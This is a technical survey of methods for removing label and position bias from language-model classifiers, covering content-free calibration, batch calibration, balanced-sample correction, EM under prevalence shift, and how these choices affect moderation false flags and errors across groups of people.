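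Reordering the same four examples in the prompt could change accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. One prompt made the model predict "Positive" too often, and raising the threshold for predicting "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy. The model could tell positive reviews from negative ones, so the fault was a constant shift in the log-odds, which subtraction can remove.

Word counts from the pre-training text are a poor substitute for label counts. Guo and Yuan looked at 14 cases in which a model almost always gave the same one of two label words and one word was at least 2.5 times as common in text as the other. The model favored the more common word in only 7 of them. The model's preference before it had seen any examples was a better predictor, matching the word it favored in 33 of 45 cases. The preference therefore has to be estimated from the model's outputs.

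Write C for everything in the prompt except the post, and r(y) for the estimated preference for label y. The correction is

adjusted score of y = log p(y|x, C) − log r(y).

The main ways to estimate r(y) are as follows.

| Inputs | What the user averages | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders such as "N/A" | Probabilities | A placeholder is no evidence for any label |
| Random words from the task's own texts | Probabilities | Shuffled words are no evidence for any label |
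| A batch of real, unlabelled inputs | Probabilities or their logarithms | The batch has a suitable mix of labels |
| A labelled sample with equal numbers of each label | Logarithms of probabilities | The evidence for the different labels cancels out |

### Inputs without content

Zhao and colleagues replace the input with a content-free placeholder and record the model's output, averaging over "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. With a prompt containing one negative and one positive review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If it gives an actual review a 60% probability of being positive, dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescaling lowers the 60% to 48%, so the label changes to "Negative".

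Bayes' rule shows what this method assumes. The output for a placeholder is

p(y|N/A, C) ∝ p(N/A|y, C) · p(y|C).

The model's label distribution for "N/A" equals the preference p(y|C) only if "N/A" is equally likely under every label. That is doubtful in content moderation, because a post that reads "N/A" is plainly harmless. Suppose a model assigns "N/A" 98% for benign and 1% each for offensive and hateful. Dividing every post's label probabilities by these numbers multiplies its odds of hateful against benign by 98, even though the model may have no label preference and may only have classified the placeholder correctly.

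Zhao and colleagues' general formula applies softmax to the divided probabilities instead of rescaling them to sum to 1. This doesn't change which label comes first, but it changes the probabilities. With two labels and no bias toward either, an output of 100% would become 88%. A user who needs probabilities should rescale.

The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but later researchers found tasks where it fails. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) applied it to a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model favours "entailment". The correction then shifts predictions on real inputs in the wrong direction. Accuracy with Google's PaLM 2-S fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

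#### Random words from the same source

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, replaced the placeholder with random words from the unlabelled texts of the task. Each string is as long as an average text, and they average the outputs over 20 strings:

r(y) = (1/20) Σ p(y|random words, C).

Fei and colleagues were addressing a label bias that does not show up when the input is "N/A". Given random English words, the model GPT-J favoured neither "hate" nor "neutral". Given random words from a hate speech dataset, it assigned 95% probability to "hate", although the dataset had nearly equal numbers of both labels. It also labelled most of the actual tweets as hateful. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias because it comes from the vocabulary of the dataset as a whole.

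On three sets of tweets about hate, irony and offensive language, their correction with random in-domain words raised GPT-3's average macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over labels) from 47.4% to 61.8% with eight examples in the prompt, compared with 49.8% for correction with content-free inputs. Without any examples, GPT-J scored 56.0% uncorrected, 65.9% with random in-domain words and 30.9% with content-free inputs.

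Words sampled at random from a collection can still carry evidence about its labels. If nine in ten texts were hateful, most of the sampled words would come from hateful texts, so a lean towards "hate" would be partly justified, and subtracting it would remove real information about the collection. The sampled strings are also unlike anything people write, and using them lowered accuracy to 65.6% on the question-answering task above.

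*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested both methods much more widely, with ten models on 279 tasks. It measured how unevenly a model performs across labels by dividing the standard deviation of the labels' accuracies by the overall accuracy. With two equally common labels, a model that is right on 90% of one and 30% of the other scores 0.5. With eight examples in the prompt, the models still scored about 0.4. For the Llama 2 models, content-free inputs improved performance little or not at all, and they made the bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Random in-domain words helped when the prompt had few examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more.

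### Averages over real inputs

Zhou and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method, batch calibration, averages the outputs over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and treats the result as the preference. This is the effective prior from the previous section, except that nobody knows whether the batch has the label mix that the model's outputs imply. If inputs arrive in small groups, the method keeps a running average:

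new average = [n · old average + average of the latest group] / (n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier groups. The label of a post can therefore depend on which other posts came with it or before it.

#### The log of the mean and the mean of the logs

Dividing by the mean probability is different from subtracting the mean log-probability, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Dividing by the mean probability subtracts the log of the mean, while subtracting the mean log-probability amounts to dividing by the geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary mean and can be much smaller. If a label gets 50% on one post and 0.5% on another, the ordinary mean is about 25% and the geometric mean is 5%. Later papers have implemented both versions under the same name. Zhang and colleagues average probabilities, while *RBCorr* describes the method as averaging their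 logarithms.

In the toy model with one yes/no feature, suppose a language model weights the feature correctly but is biased against "positive" as strongly as a classifier trained at a prevalence of 10%. It assigns a 31% chance of being positive to a case with the feature and 2.7% to a case without it. Removing the bias exactly would change these to 80% and 20%.

In a balanced batch, half the cases have the feature, so the mean probability of "positive" is

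(0.308 + 0.027) / 2 = 0.167,

not 0.1. The mean is too high because the batch contains more positives than the preference implies, and the model partly recognises them. Dividing by it corrects too little, so a case with the feature gets 0.69 where 0.80 is right, and a case without it gets 0.12 where 0.20 is right.

The mean of the logs does better on this batch. The two log-odds are −0.81 and −3.58, and their mean is −2.20, which is exactly log(0.1/0.9). To see why, write each log-odds as the preference plus the evidence:

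log-odds = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio).

Averaging the log odds over a batch gives the preference plus the mean log likelihood ratio. In the toy model, the likelihood ratio is 4 for half the batch and 1/4 for the other half, so the logarithms cancel, but they need not cancel in general. On a balanced batch, their mean is half the difference between the Kullback–Leibler divergence from positives to negatives and the divergence from negatives to positives. For the hate speech cue that appears in 80% of hateful posts and 10% of benign ones, the mean is 0.11, so subtracting the average log odds gives a post with the cue an 88% probability of being hateful instead of 89%.

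Averaging logarithms also handles simple overconfidence, where every log-odds is multiplied by the same factor c. The average is multiplied by c too, so subtracting it applies the correction at strength c, which is what the labels need, without any tuning. However, a single output of zero makes the average minus infinity.

#### Batch calibration and EM move in opposite directions

The balanced batch was favourable to the mean of the logs. The next table shows how the probability for a case with the feature changes with the share of positives in the batch. EM, the iterative method that re-estimates the label frequencies from corrected outputs, starts from the correct prior of 10% and has a large batch.

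| Positives in the batch | True probability in the batch, also EM's result | Batch calibration, log of the mean | Batch calibration, mean of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

As positives become more common, the true probability of "positive" rises. EM raises its estimate of that probability, while batch calibration lowers it. Both methods rely on the model's average output, but EM treats a higher average as a sign of more positives among the inputs, and batch calibration treats it as bias in the model. Unlabelled outputs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

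The log of the mean recovers the balanced posterior exactly when 10% of the batch is positive. But the uncorrected outputs were already right for such a batch, and correcting them cuts accuracy from 90% to 80%. Batch calibration therefore suits batches in which the labels are about equally common, or users who care about the balanced error.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 language tasks, with one example per label in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy.

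| | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Content-free inputs | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Random in-domain words | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

These are large gains for a method that performs well with about ten unlabelled inputs, but on the larger model, batch calibration lowered accuracy on three of the tasks by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Zhou and colleagues also tuned the correction strength on labelled data, which raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. Most of that gain came from two tasks, where accuracy rose by 5.7 and 8.9 points, so full strength was clearly wrong for those two.

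### A small balanced sample

In *RBCorr*, the user labels some examples and picks equal numbers of each label. The method averages the log-probability of each answer over this sample, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability in every later output. About 100 examples were enough for stable results, and larger samples added little.

The labels serve only to balance the sample. A user with labeled examples could instead fit a constant for each label, as bias-corrected temperature scaling does. This would give the exact answer in the toy model without requiring the evidence to cancel, but the fitted constants may be noisy with very few examples.

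*RBCorr* covers ten datasets and 12 models from three families. It also compares three corrections on two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets of each type.

| Model and question type | Content-free inputs | Batch calibration | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, two answers | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
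| Base, three answers | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Base, four answers | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, two answers | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Instruction-tuned, three answers | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, four answers | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The correction produced its largest gain on a yes-or-no reading test, where it raised the base model's score from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned model already scored 86.6% on that test and gained only 2.1 points, so a tuned model may not need much of what the correction does for a base model. On the four-answer questions, the models had little label bias before correction, and correcting with content-free inputs introduced one.

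Batch calibration did nearly as well as the balanced sample. This is expected because every test set had equal numbers of each label, so an ordinary batch was also roughly balanced. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the labels would help on real posts, where a random batch may be almost entirely benign.

#### The estimate does not carry over

A correction would be more convenient if a team could measure it once and reuse it. *RBCorr* tests whether reuse works by applying the averages from one setting to another that differs in only one respect. It counts a transfer as successful if at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy remain.

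| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

The 80% criterion is strict, but the averages in the last column lead to the same conclusion. A correction from another model or prompt was, on average, no better than none. The test conditions were also fairly favorable to transfer, since corrections were transferred only between models in the same family and between datasets with the same question type. A team that rewrites its prompt or updates its model should measure the preference again.

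### Removing only part of the preference

Subtracting the full batch average removes too much when that average mixes the model's preference with the real label frequencies. Zhang and colleagues' AnyJev, which reads decisions from ordinary open language models, divides each probability by its running mean raised to the power 0.75. This is logit adjustment with a correction strength of 0.75. In the toy model, with 10% positives in the batch, it gives a case with the feature a probability of 0.70, a little closer to the true 0.31 than the 0.80 from full subtraction.

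Zhang and colleagues chose 0.75 by testing 230 pairs of models and questions against correct labels, so the value is a compromise across tasks. They warn that the method assumes the label mix is not extreme. On two tasks with 20 options each, subtracting this part of the preference, when added to a separate correction for option order, raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 75.2% and from 66.8% to 67.5%.

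The result reversed on a larger test of 46,320 decisions from BEV Decision Mix, a public collection. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.0% for one model and from 67.6% to 65.6% for another, but the first model's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy slightly better after the correction. A single fixed strength evidently doesn't suit every task. A team couldn't detect a 3-point loss without some labels.

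### Prevalence shift and hate speech

In their study of prevalence shift, Iqbal and colleagues tested several of these methods on the commercial model Jev and two open models of the same kind. One of the five datasets, HateXplain, consists of social media texts sorted under three labels, and 30.9% of the texts are labelled hate speech. In the three models' average outputs, the share for hate speech was 44% to 58%.

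The researchers changed the label frequencies by resampling the test sets, then corrected the outputs with EM, starting from each model's effective prior, which they measured on a separate set of texts. They measured success by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

EM reduced Jev's error on HateXplain from 0.271 to 0.254, a small improvement that was consistent across different sets of target frequencies. On a set of financial news sentences, the error fell from 0.107 to 0.089. On the other three datasets, where the model was better calibrated, the effect was not statistically significant.

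EM leaves the preference for "hate" in place, because it corrects only for changes from the effective prior. When the label frequencies had not changed, Jev's error stayed almost the same.

Starting EM from the true label frequencies gave worse results for every language model on both datasets. Jev's error on the financial sentences rose to 0.172. As with the network that underestimated hate speech in the previous section, EM wrongly treats the model's own bias as a change in the label frequencies.

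Content-free inputs did much more damage. On HateXplain and the financial sentences, they lowered the macro-F1 of every untrained model by 7.6 to 27.0 points, and Jev's calibration error on the financial sentences rose from 0.107 to 0.472. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and often returns exactly zero for a placeholder, so the division produced weights that differed by up to six orders of magnitude between labels. Rounding can't fully explain the damage, because the open models return exact probabilities and also lost accuracy.

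#### Labels help more than better estimates

The largest improvement came from using labelled data. Iqbal and colleagues fitted bias-corrected temperature scaling on 1,921 labelled texts from HateXplain and then ran EM. This reduced Jev's calibration error under shift to 0.071, about a quarter of its original value, whereas EM alone had reduced it by only 6%.

Much of the error was unrelated to label preference. Jev assigned at least 90% confidence to its predictions on 45.5% of the unshifted test texts, but only 67.4% of those predictions were correct. A temperature can correct confidence that is too high for all labels, which an offset cannot do.

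A team with labelled examples can also train a model on them. On HateXplain, a small open model with a lightweight add-on trained on 100 labelled texts beat Jev by 7.0 points of macro-F1. A standard text classifier trained on the same dataset needed between 100 and 250 texts to beat Jev. HateXplain was Jev's weakest dataset, though. On a task that sorts customer requests into 150 kinds, the standard classifier was not clearly ahead of Jev even with nearly 15,000 examples.

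Labelled examples already in the prompt can also be used to correct the model. Reif and Schwartz estimated the model's label preference from its predictions on those examples, and for the Llama 2 models this performed best of the corrections they compared. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, use the examples to correct the model's confidence. A small network takes the language model's confidence on each example and whether its answer was right, then predicts the chance that the next answer is correct. On eight new tasks, this cut the average calibration error of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%.

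That method changes only the temperature, so it keeps the language model's top-ranked label even if a label preference put it first. Dhar and colleagues point out that methods which subtract a label prior target accuracy instead of confidence. A team that needs to correct both accuracy and confidence therefore has to use both kinds of method.

### When no offset can restore accuracy

Subtracting a preference helps only if the remaining scores still depend usefully on the input. Guo and Yuan studied cases in which the scores hardly do. They gave five models (8 to 9 billion parameters each) balanced examples labelled with various word pairs, some natural for the task and some arbitrary. When the labels were "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 settings with at least four examples.

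Three of the models were diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over several steps. The other two generate one token at a time. Both kinds showed the problem. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced two-label test, as does a model that guesses at random, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a fixed preference is the cause.

Guo and Yuan corrected the log-odds from a single pass through the model. In 45 of the 86 settings they examined, the model had collapsed onto one label.

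| Correction | Collapsed settings repaired |
|---|---|
| Content-free inputs | 16 of 45 |
| Batch calibration, judged by balanced predictions | 45 of 45 |
| Batch calibration, judged by accuracy | 36 of 45 |

Batch calibration almost guarantees the result in the middle row because subtracting the average log-odds centres the scores on zero, which usually puts about half the inputs on each side. In nine settings, the side an input fell on had no useful relation to its correct label, so the model went from giving one answer every time to giving two answers more or less at random. Balanced predictions are therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked. The same applies to the bias measure in *RBCorr*, because it compares only the shares of the predicted labels.

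The 36 successes show that the model often had the information and that a constant offset was hiding it. But the test batches had equal numbers of each label, which favours batch calibration. Because the method needs the test batch, Guo and Yuan regard it as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix for deployed systems.

Diffusion models are harder to correct because they produce an answer over several steps. Applying the correction during those steps reduced one model's share of "positive" answers from 89% to 51%. It did not change the answers for "circle" and "square" or for "true" and "false", and it is unclear why. In one diffusion model, a single pass could still separate true from false cases, but nearly all the finished answers were "true", so the later steps can apparently erase a distinction that the model had made.

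### Preference for a position in the list

Prompts often list the options with letters, for example A for benign, B for offensive and C for hateful. A model may then favour whichever option comes first, or the letter A, in addition to any preference for the word "benign". If the list never changes, these effects add up to one offset per label, which the methods above can estimate. If someone reorders the list, the old estimate applies to the wrong labels.

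Zhang and colleagues therefore treat position separately. They ask the same question once for each rotation of the list, so that every option appears in every position, and average the log-probabilities. Suppose the logit of option i in position j is

c(i) + b(j),

where c(i) depends on the option and b(j) on the position. Over all rotations, every option collects the same total of the b(j), which cancels in softmax. The constants that rescale each rotation's probabilities are the same for every option too. Averaging logarithms therefore recovers c(i) exactly, up to a constant, while averaging the probabilities themselves does not.

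Rotation removes the dependence on order but not the preference for the word "benign", which is part of c(i). Correcting the remaining bias requires a label prior.

Averaging over rotations of the option list worked well when the list was long. Across 11 models, reversing a list of 20 options changed 33% of the answers on each of two tasks. After averaging, reversal changed 14% and 18% of the answers, and accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points. All 11 models improved on both tasks. On a benchmark with two to six options per question, the correction did not measurably change accuracy.

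The remaining 14% and 18% show that the formula is only an approximation. If position simply added a constant to each logit, reversing the list after averaging would change nothing. Rotation also keeps most neighboring options together, and a model processes each option in the context of the ones before it.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because a list of 18 options requires 18 passes through the model. Zhang and colleagues stop early when the leading option is far enough ahead. In one test this took an average of 10.6 passes, and they could show with 95% confidence that the answer differed from the full average in fewer than 1% of cases. The procedure gave such a guarantee in only two of the four combinations of model and task they tried.

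Larger commercial models also depend on order. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate the sentiment of 200 film reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive", and changed the examples in the prompt to match.

| Change to the prompt | Ratings that changed, lowest to highest model |
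|---|---|
| Reversed scale | 8.5% to 19.5% |
| Different order of examples | 10.0% to 33.0% |
| Examples placed after or around the review | 13.5% to 61.5% |

Some ratings would change anyway in ordinary use, where models sample their words partly at random. With this randomness on, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings in six of the ten models than repeating the same prompt did. In the other four, the random variation was large enough to hide the effect.

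Wang and colleagues also tried existing corrections on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Correcting with content-free inputs raised the share of ratings that changed with the scale by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. PriDe, a method that estimates a prior for each position in the list, raised the share by 0.7 points. Both methods subtract the same amount from a given option or position for every review, so they could remove a preference for the number 5 but not an effect that makes the ratings of only some reviews change with the scale. Cutting the scale from five points to two or three did reduce the share of changed ratings, by 16 to 17 points.

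## Effects on moderation errors and on groups of people

Removing the label prior makes a moderation model catch more harmful posts and wrongly flag more harmless ones. Catching more harmful posts helps the targets of abuse, but the false flags burden the people who wrote harmless posts and the reviewers who check them. Learned label frequencies can also differ between groups of people, in which case the effect on each group depends on which prior the adjustment subtracts.

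### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model with a balanced threshold catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its balanced error is only 7.5%. If 1% of posts are harmful, a million posts include 10,000 harmful ones, and the model flags 9,000 of them. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless posts, so only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are correct.

| Share of posts that are harmful | Correct flags per million posts | False flags per million posts | Flags that are right |
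|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.29% | 2,610 | 49,855 | 5% |

The model and its balanced error are the same in every row. The model flags harmful posts at 18 times the rate of harmless ones, so the odds that a flagged post is harmful are 18 times the odds that a random post is harmful. The last row uses the share of tweets that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found to be hateful under Twitter's own policy in a sample of 540,000.

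A stricter threshold on the same model might catch 50% of harmful posts and wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless ones. If 1% of a million posts are harmful, this threshold would flag 5,000 posts correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so 72% of flags would be correct. Switching to the balanced threshold would catch 4,000 more harmful posts and wrongly flag 47,520 more harmless ones, about 12 for each additional harmful post caught.

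### Whether the false flags are acceptable

The case for accepting the false flags is that missed posts can do serious harm and a flagged post doesn't have to be removed. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones. The platform then removes 8,100 harmful posts and 2,475 harmless ones, so 77% of removals are right. These rates may be optimistic, because posts that the model misclassifies are often hard for people to judge too.

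Tonneau and colleagues give this case some support. About 80% of the hateful tweets in their audit were still online five months after posting. No classifier they tested had both high precision and high recall at any threshold, and GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, caught most hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many others. But the best classifiers ranked tweets well enough to guide reviewers, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a team that reviewed the top 3.2% of a million tweets would read 32,000 and find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22.

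They also simulated a system in which reviewers start with tweets that score high on both predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators the company had reported, the system prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it for English tweets would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10%.

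When there are only two labels, the correction doesn't change how items are ranked, so it doesn't help a team that reviews a fixed number of the highest-ranked items. It matters when the system automatically flags every item that scores above a fixed threshold.

A balanced threshold is hardest to justify when flags trigger automatic removal. The platform in the example would delete 49,500 harmless posts to remove 9,000 harmful ones, using a threshold that ignores a base rate the team could have measured. At this prevalence, choosing this threshold means counting a missed harmful post as 99 times as bad as a false flag, which might be defensible for a credible threat but hardly for a mild insult.

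False flags also don't fall evenly on users. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the classifiers in the audit scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were merely offensive. The classifiers also mistook tweets that quoted hate for tweets that expressed it, so people who report or criticise abuse are at particular risk of having their tweets removed. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, cites earlier work that found surface features of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than those of "White-aligned English".

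Such a correlation can concentrate false flags on one group. In a made-up example, a tenth of harmless posts are in a dialect that the model wrongly flags 10% of the time, while it wrongly flags 4.4% of other harmless posts. The overall rate is still 5%, but writers of the dialect receive 9,900 of the 49,500 false flags, a fifth of the total. Lowering the threshold for everyone would increase false flags for both groups and would not remove the disparity.

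### Classifiers trained at one prevalence and used at another

A threshold can fail badly when the data used to set it contain almost no harmless text. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) evaluated their Polish safety classifier on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 toxic prompts of which 97% concern crime. A program that gives every text only the label "crime" scores 0.910 on their test portion by micro F1, a measure that pools the decisions for all categories. With so few negatives, flagging everything barely lowers the score, and thresholds tuned on this set flagged "crime" on every safe input. Tuning them on more balanced data gave a usable model, but it caught fewer of the toxic prompts.

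In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on a collection in which 45% of texts were harmful or potentially unsafe. They then ran these and several other safety models on 3,000 random user prompts. The table shows their percentages as counts.

| Model | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, revised thresholds | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
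| Bielik Guard 0.1B, original thresholds | 110 | 74 | 36 | 67% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |

The number of correct flags varies much less across models than the number of false ones. Nearly nine in ten of Qwen3Guard's flags were false. The comparison is imperfect because annotators judged each model by that model's own definition of unsafe content. They labelled only prompts that at least one model had flagged, so the number of unsafe prompts that every model missed is unknown.

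The top two rows show the trade-off in two versions of one system. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the difference to a corrected threshold for crime. On the random prompts, the revision removed 17 false flags and lost 8 correct ones. On the toxic prompts in Gadzi Język, it reduced recall from 70% to 56%. A team that looked only at the toxic prompts would have rejected the revision, even though it almost halved the number of false flags in ordinary use.

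Training on 45% harmful text did not ruin Bielik Guard's precision. One reason is that the model has a separate output for each of five categories, and these made up only 4.5% to 14% of the training texts. Another is that the class-conditional distribution changed. The researchers had filtered the training collection for dangerous topics, so its safe texts were probably harder to recognise as safe than ordinary prompts. The small model wrongly flagged about 3% of negatives per category on held-out texts from that collection, but only 0.63% of random prompts in any category. However, the model tested on the held-out texts had also seen fewer training examples.

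Adjusting the prior can also hurt moderation. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues measured detection by average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean score was 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Some of the decline reflects the lower prevalence of hate, because random guessing has an average precision equal to the prevalence. But the kinds of hate also differed. For most of the languages and countries, political hate was much more common in the random tweets than in academic datasets, and detection was better where the two sources had similar targets (a correlation of 0.76). Changing the prior cannot improve a model's ability to recognise kinds of hate that it has rarely seen.

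Based on these studies, a team can't reliably use a benchmark to predict what share of its flags will be wrong. It has to label a random sample of its own flagged posts, which takes far fewer labels than sampling all posts when harmful posts are rare.

### When the prior differs between groups

Suppose a model reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a surgeon or a nurse. In its training data, 20% of the women and 60% of the men are surgeons. A biography's description of the work is three times as likely to come from a surgeon as from a nurse, whatever the person's gender. By Bayes' rule,

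log-odds of "surgeon" = log 3 + log[π(g) / (1 − π(g))],

where π(g) is the share of surgeons in gender group g. If the biography is about a woman, the odds are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the probability is 0.43. If it is about a man, the odds are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and the probability is 0.82.

The table shows the effect of removing different priors, assuming equal numbers of women and men, which makes the overall share of surgeons 40%.

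| What the correction removes | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| The overall share of surgeons | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Only the link between gender and occupation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Each group's own share of surgeons | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Subtracting the overall prior multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5, so the man's odds are still six times the woman's. Ordinary logit adjustment leaves this kind of bias in place, even if it makes surgeons and nurses equally common overall.

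Subtracting each group's own log prior gives 0.75 for both groups, which reflects only the evidence in the text. Someone who wants to ignore gender but still account for nurses outnumbering surgeons would aim for 0.67. The two goals are easy to confuse because both remove the difference between the groups.

#### What the group correction assumes

The correction requires identifying the group correctly for every input. If a program mistakes the woman for a man and subtracts the men's prior, her probability falls to 0.33, while mistaking the man for a woman raises his to 0.95. These errors can therefore leave a larger gap than the correction was meant to remove.

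The model's effective prior must also exactly match the prior that the correction subtracts. If the model exaggerates the shares in the training data, treating 10% of women and 70% of men as surgeons, subtracting the true shares gives 0.57 for women and 0.82 for men. A team could measure the effective prior for each gender, but only on inputs with a known label mix.

Finally, the text has to be equally strong evidence for the label in both groups. If the description favoured "surgeon" by three to one for men but only two to one for women, the corrected probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.67. That gap would come from the evidence, and removing it would need a separate justification.

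Wei and colleagues extend their DROPS method to group-specific priors by learning a separate set of adjustments for each group. They suggest using this extension when the group is readily available at test time, such as the type of device that produced an image. Their reported group experiments used a simpler version that applies the same adjustments to every group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender correlates with hair colour, the simpler version raised accuracy in the worst group from 44.9% to 79.4%. Average accuracy, with groups weighted as in the training data, fell from 95.3% to 90.7%, so the classifier made more errors on people in the common groups.

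The same method helped less on Waterbirds, where models tend to classify birds by their background. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 77.1%, while retraining the network's last layer on balanced data raised it to 92.0%. A single adjustment shifts every prediction toward the same class, so it cannot correct both waterbirds on land that are classified as land birds and land birds on water that are classified as waterbirds.

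### Experiments on biographies

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested group-specific corrections on biographies of attorneys and paralegals. They fine-tuned six language models on data in which 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women. They then tested the models on 582 biographies with the same link between gender and occupation, no link, or the reverse link. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for models fine-tuned only to predict the label. A score of 0.5 means random ranking, and 1 means perfect ranking.

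| Method | Same association | No association | Reversed association |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Batch calibration | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Batch calibration, separately by gender | 0.682 | 0.927 | 0.613 |
| Content-free inputs, separately by gender | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Average over both genders | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

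Ordinary batch calibration did not change the ranking of the biographies because it shifts every biography's log-odds by the same amount. Calibrating separately by gender can change the ranking because men's and women's biographies get different shifts.

Batch calibration by gender worked well only when gender and occupation were unrelated in the test data. When 95% of the women are attorneys, their biographies describe attorneys' work on average, and the method removes this evidence as if it were bias. It does the same in the opposite direction when most women are paralegals. The method therefore needs occupations to be balanced within each gender, which a team without labels cannot check.

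The content-free version avoids this problem. The researchers wrote male and female versions of ten short biographies that contained no information about the person's work, and used the model's answers to estimate a prior for each gender. This method ranked biographies well on all three test sets. On a second task, however, where models graded mathematical solutions that came with a user's opinion about whether they were correct, it did not always work. When the association between opinion and correctness was reversed, content-free calibration for each opinion scored 0.430, worse than random ranking.

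Matton and colleagues propose having another language model rewrite the biography with the other gender, then averaging the classifier's probabilities for the two versions. In the surgeon example, this gives (0.43 + 0.82)/2 = 0.62 for both people. They prove that any fixed weighting of the versions ranks examples as well as the best predictor that ignores gender, provided the text evidence is independent of gender within each occupation. The resulting probabilities are generally off. In this example, the correct probability with the overall prior kept is 0.67, not 0.62.

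The right weights depend on the text. The description in the example makes "surgeon" more likely, and most surgeons in the training data are men, so the male version should get a weight of 61%. This gives exactly 0.67. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version. Their estimates worked well for models fine-tuned on the full text of the biographies but poorly for those fine-tuned only on the labels.

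The strong association was artificial. Without fine-tuning, the same six models scored 0.814 on the test set with the training association and 0.762 on the one with that association reversed, so they relied on gender much less. Batch calibration by gender lowered these scores to 0.568 and 0.564. Applying a group correction to a model with little group bias can therefore considerably harm its performance.

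### Fairness between labels

Papers on rare labels often use "fairness" to mean similar error rates across labels. *Class-attribute Priors*, by Zhang and colleagues, tunes post-hoc adjustments for several such goals on a photograph dataset with 100 labels. The table compares plain logit adjustment with a tuned strength to their method, which also accounts for how hard each label is to predict.

| Measure (lower is better) | No correction | Logit adjustment | Their method |
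|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced error | 61.9% | 58.2% | 57.6% |
| Standard deviation of the labels' error rates | 27.1 | 18.4 | 13.2 |
| Average error on the worst fifth of labels | 97.0% | 84.7% | 82.2% |

Logit adjustment achieved most of the possible gain in balanced error, but it left the labels' error rates more uneven than necessary.

A classifier with equal error rates across labels can still have unequal error rates across groups of people. For example, a model could misclassify 25% of surgeons and 25% of nurses, yet miss nearly every female surgeon if it recognised enough male ones. A team can only detect this by measuring errors for each combination of label and group.

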